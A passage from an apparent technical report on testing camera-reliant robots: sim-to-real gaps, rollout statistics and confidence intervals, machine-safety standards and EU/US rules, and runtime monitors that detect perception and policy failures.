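Simulators usually leave out automatic exposure, so they may overstate vision failures in steady dim light and understate them when the light changes suddenly. Testers can measure the effect of automatic exposure by running each lighting condition twice, once with it on and once with the exposure locked, a control that Cowling's experiment lacked.

Simulated reflections are also unreliable, because realistic ones require exact shapes and carefully measured material properties that most simulated objects lack. A simulated depth sensor may return a perfect reading from a glass that a real sensor would miss. Simulated contact forces are only approximate.

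How well simulation matches reality varies with the condition. Pumacay and colleagues repeated four of their simulated tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed copies of the objects. The simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones overall. For individual kinds of change, the figure ranged from about 46% to 94%, with camera position near the bottom and table colour at the top. The researchers trained one policy in simulation and another on real demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how well a simulator predicts how a particular policy will behave.

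LIBERO-VPro tested π0.5 and LaWAM, a world-action model, on a real arm with one change from each of its four groups. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Condition | Pick and place, π0.5 | Pick and place, LaWAM | Move an object, π0.5 | Move an object, LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target hidden from scene camera only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
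| Distractor in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene camera delayed | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Most of the simulated weaknesses reappeared. The exception was the delayed camera, which ruined π0.5's pick-and-place task but made no difference when π0.5 only had to move an object across the table. Suh and colleagues got a very different result with a black scene camera. In their test, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials on another arm. The training, task and robot all differed, so a tester can't assume that either result will hold for a new product.

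Tests on a real robot are slow, so testers have to choose which simulated cases to repeat. They should include the cases with the worst predicted results. They should also include some that the robot passed in simulation, because otherwise they will never discover a hazard that the simulator missed. For cases involving people, they can use a dummy hand and start at low speed.

### How many rollouts are enough?

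A robot can complete ten rollouts without failing and still have a high failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 26%, that chance is still about 5% after ten rollouts, so ten rollouts without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%.

| Rollouts with no failures | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
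|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot completes n rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. If one fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. At a minute and a half each, including resetting the scene, 3,000 rollouts take 75 hours, and that covers only one condition.

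Simulation can easily supply thousands of rollouts, but the resulting upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent and resemble actual use. Repeating ten cup positions 300 times each gives less information than testing 3,000 different positions, and 3,000 rollouts at noon don't show how the robot performs at dusk. Each new version of the policy also needs new evidence.

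When some rollouts fail, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, but it breaks down at the extremes. For 0 successes in 100 it gives 0% plus or minus nothing, as if the answer were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this:

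(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of rollouts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports its results this way. It tested whether simulated robots follow instructions by replaying each starting scene several times and naming a different target object each time. A policy got credit for a scene only if it moved the correct object first every time. The best of the ten policies in the main comparison did so in 17 of 100 scenes, with an interval of 11% to 26%. The second-best did so in 9, with an interval of 5% to 16%. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two policies remains uncertain. Three policies scored zero, with an interval of 0% to 4%.

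In Li and colleagues' test, a robot that ignored the instructions and chose at random would get credit in 16% of scenes. The ten policies had a pooled score of 3.9%, which is below chance, so they were systematically favouring certain objects. The interval for this pooled figure, 3% to 5%, is probably too narrow because it counts the same 100 scenes once for each policy. A GPT-6 agent got credit in 44 of 50 scenes, or 88% (interval 76% to 94%), which shows that the tasks were possible.

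Several of their other practices are worth copying. They chose the starting scenes before seeing any results and used the same ones for every policy. They decided in advance which tasks could count towards each measure, counted timeouts as failures, and reported missing records separately. They also logged which objects moved, and found that the robot had displaced a distractor in 84.6% of failures on one group of tasks.

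Testing more conditions makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80% in each of 20 conditions, and a tester runs ten rollouts of each. There is about an even chance that at least one condition will show five or fewer successes. The tester should therefore rerun the condition that looks worst and judge it only on the new rollouts. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% between two conditions takes about 200 rollouts of each, so a typical robot experiment with ten or twenty can detect only large effects.

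### What a test report should contain

Someone who wasn't present should be able to tell from the report what the robot's cameras recorded, what the robot touched and whether it passed. For each condition, that means recording:

- the light at the object in lux, and the position and colour of the lamps
- exposure, gain and white balance, and whether each was automatic or locked
- the average brightness of the images, the share of pixels that were pure black or white, the share of missing depth readings, and the age of each image when the robot acted on it
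- the versions of the policy, the camera software and the motor controller
- successes, contacts, drops, peak forces, displaced objects and near misses, with the number of rollouts and a confidence interval for each rate
- every rollout the testers excluded, and why

The image measurements would answer questions like the one about OpenVLA's perfect score in changed light. The contact records are just as important, because they show when a robot completed its task unsafely.

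Testers have to write down the pass criteria before the first rollout. For the cup robot, one criterion might be that in each listed lighting condition it completes at least 270 of 300 rollouts and never presses on the dummy hand harder than a stated limit. If it never exceeds that limit in the 300 rollouts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it does so in less than 1% of rollouts in that condition. The number of rollouts must also be fixed in advance, since a tester who is free to continue until the figures look good will eventually get a pass. Fixing the force limit in advance is just as important, because Fan and colleagues' count of unsafe successes depended heavily on the limit used, so anyone choosing it afterwards could largely choose the result.

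## What do safety standards require of robots that rely on cameras?

Published standards specify where a protective sensor must go, what it must detect and how often it may fail, so testers can take some of their pass criteria from them. Most come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following them is usually voluntary, but it helps a company show that its product meets the law.

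### Protection without recognition

Traditional machine safety doesn't depend on recognising objects. A fence keeps people away from a robot, and a switch stops the robot if someone opens the gate. A light curtain runs a row of beams across an opening and stops the machine when anything blocks one. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the floor area and stops the machine when anything comes inside a set boundary. Where people and robots have to share a space, limits on force and speed are meant to make contact harmless.

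None of these needs to distinguish a hand from a box. In the fatal accident in Goseong, an officer thought the sensor had correctly detected the box the man was carrying. A light curtain would have reacted to the man too, but a packing plant that uses one needs a way to let boxes through without letting people through.

Designers also build these devices so that a fault in the device stops the machine. A light curtain has to keep sending an "all clear" signal for the machine to run, so a cut cable stops it just as a blocked beam does. An ordinary camera lacks this protection, because a frozen image can look exactly like a live view of an empty room.

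ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, draws on all these methods. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the main changes in the 2025 edition include clearer requirements for the reliability of protective functions, two classes of robot with different requirements, and rules on cybersecurity where it affects safety. The new edition also incorporates the requirements for robots that work alongside people.

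Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. Part 1 excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can reach. An arm that the standard covers when it packs cups in a factory could therefore fall outside it when it puts cups on trays in a kitchen.

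### What "safety-rated" means in numbers

A safety function is the whole chain from sensor to motor. For example, a scanner detects a leg, a controller processes the signal and a switch cuts the power. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of such functions by performance level. The level a machine needs depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

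| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The last column is based on a machine that runs day and night. An arm needs level d if it could crush a hand and people rarely approach it but couldn't dodge it.

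These figures mainly concern breakdowns, such as a failed chip or a switch that sticks. The standards deal with design mistakes separately, through rules on how to develop and test the device. A camera with reliable electronics could therefore meet the figure for level d and still fail to detect someone in dark clothes every evening.

Suppose missed people did count as dangerous failures, and that someone entered the danger zone ten times an hour. Level d would then allow at most one miss in ten million entries. By the rule for rare failures in the previous section, testers would need about 30 million entries without a miss to show that a robot met this limit, which would take more than 340 years.

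A light curtain responds to a simple physical event, a blocked beam, so engineers can work out what could go wrong and check it with a modest number of tests. They have no comparable way to list everything that could make a learned detector miss a person.

### How far away must the safeguard be?

A protective device helps only if the machine stops before the person reaches it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the hazard and the place where the protective device reacts. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

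S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm. T is the time from the sensor's first reaction until the danger has stopped. D_DS is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. Z covers problems specific to the installation, such as measurement error, reflections and weakening brakes. The 2010 edition had a single allowance instead of D_DS and Z.

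If a robot arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres in that time. Suppose a scanner at ankle height detects the person's leg when their outstretched hand is 0.85 metres closer to the arm, and its readings can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The separation distance is then 1.43 metres, and the allowances for reach and measurement error make up two-thirds of it.

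Slow processing also adds to the distance, by 16 centimetres for each extra tenth of a second. A system that needs 0.7 seconds per image, as GlassGuard does, would add 1.12 metres. According to Pilz, a company that measures the stopping time has to use the slowest of ten measurements. Ten measurements seem reasonable for a switch and a brake, but a computer running a large model may have much longer delays that occur only once in thousands of images.

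If the robot itself is moving and the person's direction is unknown, the formula gains another term:

S_M = v₀T − ½d·tₘ² + ½a·t_c²

In this formula, v₀ is the robot's speed, d its braking rate, tₘ the braking time, a any acceleration before the controller responds and t_c the controller's response time. If a robot moving steadily at 1 m/s responds in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, it travels 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 metres. This brings the distance to 0.68 metres before the other allowances.

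The standard covers people aged 14 and over, and it leaves out running, jumping and falling. A child running at 4 m/s covers 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, two and a half times as far as a walking adult, so a company that puts a robot in a home or park can't simply copy the figures used for factories.

ISO also requires extra protection against an unexpected restart wherever a person can get completely inside the protected space, because someone who has walked through a light curtain no longer blocks its beams.

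### How laboratories test a protective sensor

Laboratories test protective sensors with simple objects that stand in for people. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the test objects in IEC 61496-3, which covers laser scanners and similar devices, as cylinders and cones the size of a body, a leg or another body part. One covering for these objects is black and reflects 1.8% of light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. Another is white and reflects 80% to 90%, and a third reflects light straight back to the sensor. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person.

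IEC 61496 also includes ambient-light tests, in which the laboratory shines various lamps, some of them flashing, at the sensor. The device must keep working normally under moderate interference. Under stronger interference it may stop the machine needlessly, but it must not leave a person unprotected. A robot's success rate in poor light doesn't show whether it meets such a requirement.

IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors more broadly, including combinations of sensors that don't fit an established device type. As a technical specification, it has less standing than a full international standard. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that it is one of the few such documents that consider children.

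### A park robot whose camera did not count

Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years evaluating service robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. The park robot was about waist-high and drove over the grass looking for cigarette ends and bottle caps. It had a bumper and a camera that recorded colour and depth, but only the bumper was part of a safety function.

The team tested the camera anyway, as if it were a protective device. Because existing test objects represent adult workers, they made their own to represent a standing five-year-old, a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and the leg of a charcoal grill. The grill leg was a chrome pipe 11 millimetres thick. A robot that knocked over a real grill could scatter hot coals.

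The robot usually detected the objects but missed the grill leg in at least one test. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so there is no detection rate. A certified laser scanner might not have done much better, since thin, shiny pipes are hard for those to detect too. The camera had no safety rating, so even a perfect result would not have made it a protective device.

The bumper reacts only after contact, so the robot's safety depended on how hard it hit. The team drove the robot at its normal speed of 0.3 m/s into devices that measure force and imitate the softness of the human body. They report that the robot exceeded the acceptable force when a person drove it faster by remote control. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so a bumper that is safe at one speed can be inadequate at twice that speed.

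The underpass robot, a larger sweeping machine with a certified laser scanner, stopped in time for a black test cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. But the team carried out the safety tests in closed-off areas, with the park robot on artificial grass. They did not repeat the tests in public because the robots had not changed, even though the light, ground and people had, and these matter as much as the robot's design when it relies on a camera.

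### Can a camera be safety-rated?

ISO 13855 lists two kinds of camera that can already serve as protective devices. One watches a known pattern, such as markings on a surface, and stops the machine when anything hides part of it, so it detects the kind of occlusion that confuses many robot policies. The other uses stereo vision to detect whether something has entered the protected space. Neither needs to identify the object.

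SICK, a sensor manufacturer, advertises its safeVisionary2 time-of-flight camera as meeting performance level c. That is useful for some mobile robots, but it falls short of the level d that the crushing arm needs. Manufacturers like SICK also help write the rules. In SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), its standards manager says the company was heavily involved in many of the updates to ISO 13855. Such expertise is valuable, but the company's involvement is a reason to rely on the camera's certificate rather than its advertising.

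A certificate states the function that the assessor examined, the standard and the performance level. It matters just as much how large an object the device detects, at what distance and in what light. "Certified" in an advertisement may refer only to a processor or to the way a company develops software, which would not establish that a robot using that processor or software stops for a person.

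People who expect learned vision to qualify soon can point to these cameras and to European rules that now provide for machine learning in safety functions. An older device such as a scanner stops for a cardboard box as readily as for a child. A learned detector that could reliably tell them apart would avoid many needless stops, and workers would have less reason to switch it off.

The sceptics' best argument is that test pieces reveal little about whether a learned detector will detect people. A scanner that detects a black cylinder will probably detect a black trouser leg of the same size, because both return about the same amount of light. A learned person detector might ignore the cylinder because it isn't a person, or detect the cylinder and miss a child crouching beside a bin. Retraining adds to the problem because the new version may make different mistakes.

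The sceptics have the stronger case for now. The certified cameras are mostly evidence that a camera can measure whether a space is occupied, which is much easier than recognising people. None of the evidence here shows a learned detector reaching level d as the only protection between a person and a dangerous robot arm.

### Robots that fall over when they stop

All the devices described so far work by stopping the machine, but a two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over, whereas a fixed arm with its brakes on stays where it is. ISO 13855 excludes the risk of falls due to gravity, so its formula doesn't cover this. A toppling humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone standing well beyond a 0.48-metre gap.

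In 2025 an ISO group was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Such a robot may need to stay powered, step back or lower itself to the ground before it is safe. Each of these takes time and requires working sensors, so a humanoid may depend on its perception even during an emergency stop.

### New European rules for machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess before sale. Two of them involve safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for separate safety components and the other for machines with such systems built in.

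If a robot's policy only moves cups and a scanner protects people, the policy isn't performing a safety function, so it wouldn't fall into either category on that ground. It is less clear that "self-evolving" includes a detector that was trained on data in the factory but doesn't change after it is sold.

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements, but lawmakers amended it in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) report that Parliament and then the Council approved a package of simplifications in June. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that the package removed machinery and its AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to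 add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

That could leave a gap of about 19 months after the Regulation takes effect. Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove such brakes from the high-risk category. The general duty to build safe machinery still applies, but the missing record is a realistic concern, since the Tempe investigation depended on such data.

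### Hazards without a fault

The software in the Tempe car did what Uber had designed it to do, so its behavior would not count as a fault under a standard that covers only breakdowns.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard in road vehicles. It requires developers to look for conditions that expose a weakness in a system that is working as designed, such as low sun or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They must then reduce the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and how to argue that a learned component is safe enough. Neither sets a single accuracy figure that a camera system must reach, and much therefore depends on how thoroughly a developer searches for dangerous situations.

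These documents concern road vehicles, but the same approach suits a robot arm under a kitchen lamp, because the arm can reach for a shadow even when all its parts are working.

### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

The United States has taken a more concrete approach with a rule known as FMVSS 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. The text in force, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to avoid touching a pedestrian dummy at all in these tests:

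| Dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Also tested in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Yes |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | No |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | Yes |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 | Yes |

In the dark tests, ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, and the car has to pass once with low beams and once with high beams. These tests are demanding, but the daylight tests begin at 2,000 lux, so the rule has no tests at dusk or under ordinary street lamps. The woman in Tempe was crossing from the left at night, in front of a car going about 72 km/h, and no dark test covers that direction or that speed.

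Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. Despite its title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal that is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands. NHTSA reports that cars from the 2025 model year have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

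The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the agency originally expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". The agency argues that more time will produce more reliable systems, and it has asked for data on needless braking. The current rule requires two daylight tests for needless braking, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked vehicles. Neither test targets shadows, which drivers described in many complaints about phantom braking.

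The rule's tests also exclude driving into glare from a low sun and driving in rain or fog. The car must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused solely by something blocking a sensor, such as mud on a lens, and show the driver a warning light if it finds one. Low sun doesn't block the lens, so a warning depends on whether the system detects the problem or reduces its own performance in response.

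## Can a robot tell that it cannot see properly?

A robot arm in a badly lit kitchen needs a way to detect that its view is poor. Engineers provide this with runtime monitors, which are programs that check a working robot for signs that its perception or policy is failing. Most calculate a score several times a second and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Why a model's confidence is a poor alarm

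The obvious score to use is the model's own confidence. Many models give each possible answer i a number zᵢ and convert the numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If an image classifier gives "cup", "bowl" and "carton" scores of 8, 2 and 1, the softmax function converts them to a 99.7% probability of "cup". Scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter. A dark image that lowers every score by the same amount therefore leaves the confidence unchanged. The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, even if the object is none of the three.

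According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a well-calibrated policy's confidence matches its chance of success. Some models are badly calibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions about pictures. Its average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. The answers were short, which may have inflated the confidence, but an alarm triggered by low confidence would still have been useless.

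Researchers usually evaluate such a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for successful rollouts.

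In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.45 for the confidence of OpenVLA, one of the older VLAs. Retraining the policy on its own successes and failures raised this to 0.73, while its success rate fell from 58% to 55%. Confidence can therefore become useful, but a developer has to train for it. *VLAConf* (2026) trained an add-on to estimate π0.5's chance of success, but its results suggest that a few very confident failures remained under new lighting.

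### Checking the images

A simpler monitor checks the camera images instead of the policy. It can calculate the average brightness, the share of pixels that are fully black or white, and the amount of fine detail, which drops when the image blurs. These checks take little computation and are easy to understand, but a sharp image of a plain white wall also has little detail, and automatic exposure can give a noisy image normal brightness. A sharp, well-lit image of a mirror would pass every check, even though the reflection could mislead the robot.

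Repeated frames are easier to detect. Sensor noise makes every live image slightly different, so an exact repeat suggests the camera has frozen. An image's timestamp shows how old it is, unless the fault puts new timestamps on old images.

Even a good check can make a robot fail at its task if the response is crude. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that paused a simulated arm whenever its images were too old or repeated. With images three frames late, the π0 model succeeded in 76% of rollouts without the rule and in none with it, because the rule kept the arm paused.

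When the images froze completely, the rule paused the arm at 97% of its decisions. The researchers still counted all 2,000 rollouts as "unprotected" because the rule never formally ended the task. That label makes the rule look more dangerous than it probably was.

### Comparing images with joint positions

ActFovea, Yu and colleagues' system, checks whether the camera images match the robot's movements. From the joint positions and recent commands, it calculates where the gripper should appear in each camera's image and which way it should be moving. It then compares this prediction with the gripper in the actual image. If the joints have turned but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old.

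The system also estimates how late the images are, so it can treat a short delay differently from a freeze. With the three-frame delay, it raised π0's success rate from 76% to 86%. With frozen images, it stopped the arm safely in all 2,000 rollouts, after an average of two more small movements. Success with normal images stayed at about 93%, so false alarms can't have caused many tasks to fail.

This is a strong result for a fault that causes some of the most dangerous movements. But the tests were all simulated and used the same four kinds of disturbance that the system was designed for. A real robot would also need accurate camera positions, and a knocked camera could look like a fault in the images. While the arm is still, a live picture and a frozen one can look almost the same.

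A match between the camera images and the joints' movements also doesn't show that the robot has understood the scene. If the gripper heads for the sugar bowl instead of the cup, the images will still match the movement.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A monitor can detect that kind of mistake using the policy's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes from each image and instruction. One method compares these with features stored from earlier runs of the policy, much as Majumdar and colleagues did with edited photographs. A large distance means the scene is unlike those in the earlier runs.

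Unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure. *SAFE* (2025) points out that general-purpose policies often meet new tasks and can succeed at them, so its detector, a small network, learns from both successful and failed runs. Features from failed runs tended to fall in the same region even when the tasks differed, so the detector may work on tasks it wasn't trained on. It adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

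Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained failure detectors on successes alone. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would give 50%. Those figures average the best detector's result in each test, so a developer who had to choose one detector in advance would probably do worse. The detectors also sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was closed, and made little use of the images.

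### Looking for disagreement

Another approach is to have the policy generate several movements from the same image and measure how much they differ. Large differences may mean the policy is uncertain, but they may also mean there are several good ways to reach the cup, such as going left or right of the kettle.

Lee and Har (2026) tried to separate these causes (*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*). They made four slightly altered copies of the robot-control model π0.5 and gave all five models the same random starting point, so that any disagreement came from differences between the models. In three groups of tasks with moved objects, using this disagreement to detect failures gave AUROCs of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Repeated sampling from one model gave 0.94, 0.85 and 0.48.

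The weakest result came from a group in which π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time. Positional bias could explain it. Slightly altered copies of a policy may all reach for the place where the object used to be, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

*SAFE* compared several of these signals on simulated tasks. The table gives average AUROCs, using the best version of each signal on new tasks.

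| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement between successive predictions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Distance from stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE's trained detector | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Some signals don't work with every policy, so their averages cover slightly different sets of policies. Sampling ten movements made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a related VLA, 2.2 times slower.

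The AUROCs use each rollout's highest score, so a score that rises only after the robot has dropped the cup counts as much as one that rises earlier. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, one method that compared successive predictions nearly always raised its alarm after a successful rollout would have finished.

### Which signals predict a collision?

*Successful but Unsafe* tested how well each signal predicted a collision within the next three movements. The tests used six navigation systems that follow written directions through simulated homes.

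Signals from the policies themselves, such as how evenly they rated their options, had AUROCs from 0.301 to 0.673 in the main test. Even a signal with an AUROC of 0.301 carries some information, because reversing it would give 0.699. But the signals' direction and strength varied between systems, so an engineer would have to work out what each signal means for each policy.

Distances from a depth sensor did better, at 0.759 to 0.832. Movement history scored highest, at 0.862 to 0.981, using a simple rule that predicts another collision if the robot has already tried to move forward from the same position in the same direction and hardly moved. Only one of the rule's alarms was wrong across all the runs.

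The rule works well partly because these robots kept pushing against the same obstacles. It can't warn of the first contact, which is the one that matters to a person in the way. In places where the robot had not yet become stuck, depth still scored 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the policy signals. The depth readings were simulated, though, and cleaner than a real sensor's would be near a glass door.

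### Setting the alarm threshold

Even a good score needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from successful rollouts and limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

Suppose engineers want at most 10% of the cup robot's successful rollouts to set off an alarm:

1. They record 50 successful rollouts under the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. They note the highest alarm score in each rollout and sort the 50 values from lowest to highest.
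3. They calculate which value to use. With n rollouts and a false-alarm limit of α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so they use the 46th.
4. If the 46th value is 0.62, the robot raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.62.

If the next successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places exceed the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed. A stricter limit requires more successful rollouts, with at least 99 needed for a limit of 1%.

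The 9.8% is an average over many possible sets of 50 rollouts. For one particular set, the long-run false-alarm rate could easily be 6% or 14%. *SAFE*, like Xu and colleagues, also lets the threshold change during the rollout, because a score that is normal during a grasp may be unusual on the way to the cup.

The guarantee says nothing about missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

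### What happens when the light changes?

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying similar, which is a problem for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar ones. Suppose the engineers calibrated the cup robot in daylight, and in the evening the light from a single lamp raises every score by 0.15. If half of the daylight rollouts peaked above 0.47, about half of the successful evening rollouts will set off an alarm. It is more dangerous if the evening light lowers the scores of failing rollouts, because the monitor will then miss more of them and give no sign of it.

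Xu and colleagues saw many false alarms on real robots. They calibrated the detectors in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel that a robot had to fold and added a blue spatula, or gave a cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Most detectors flagged most of the runs, including successful ones. Some of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly reasonable. Moving a simulated camera by 10 centimetres caused far fewer false alarms.

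*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often thresholds kept false alarms within a set limit across 14 runs. Some runs used different new tasks, while others changed only the random split of the familiar rollouts. Standard conformal thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, depending on the limit, but in at most 21% on new tasks. Some runs on familiar tasks are expected to exceed the limit, since the guarantee holds only on average.

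The paper's own method limits missed failures as well as false alarms, and gives no threshold when the data can't support both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. That result is useful because the developer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. The thresholds the method did give always kept false alarms within the limit on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they did so in 40% to 86% of cases.

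*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range of conditions than the robot is expected to meet. In its tests, a 5% limit on violations held in four of five scenarios but failed in the fifth, where one setting went beyond the calibrated range and the typical violation rate reached 8.7%. For the cup robot, following this recommendation would mean including evening rollouts and some in dimmer light than expected.

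In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a SAFE-style detector on scenes altered by changes such as added clutter and reworded instructions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot running π0, the altered scenes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine threshold settings. But calling every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73, because most rollouts did fail.

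### Can a vision-language model act as a lookout?

A general vision-language model can also judge from camera images whether a scene looks dangerous, with no training on the particular robot. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 25 recordings of mobile robots indoors and in crowds. Each model labelled 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from the measured distance to people and obstacles.

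The best accuracy was 73.4%, only slightly better than the 71.6% or so that a program would get by always answering "safe". No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments, or about 15 out of 1,419.

The models did better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing before 86 unsafe events. In the best set-ups, a warning came before 84 of them. But that figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a program that warned constantly would have scored 86.

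They therefore also calculated how early a warning has to come:

T = t_reaction + v/a + t_margin

A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. At 1 m/s and 2 m/s², that is half a second. With another half-second to react and a half-second margin, the robot needs 1.5 seconds' warning.

Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as useful if it came at least that early, but no more than five seconds earlier than that. The best set-up gave useful warnings for only 19 of the 86 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11, and not at all for 7. When they allowed only one extra second instead of five, the number of useful warnings fell to 9.

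These were fairly small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger ones may well do better, but they would also take longer to answer, leaving less warning time. The tests used recordings, so they can't show whether a robot that acted on the warnings would have had fewer collisions.

### Balancing missed failures and false alarms

As with automatic braking in cars, a lower threshold catches more failures, and catches them sooner, at the cost of more false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an alarm is right:

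P(failure | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

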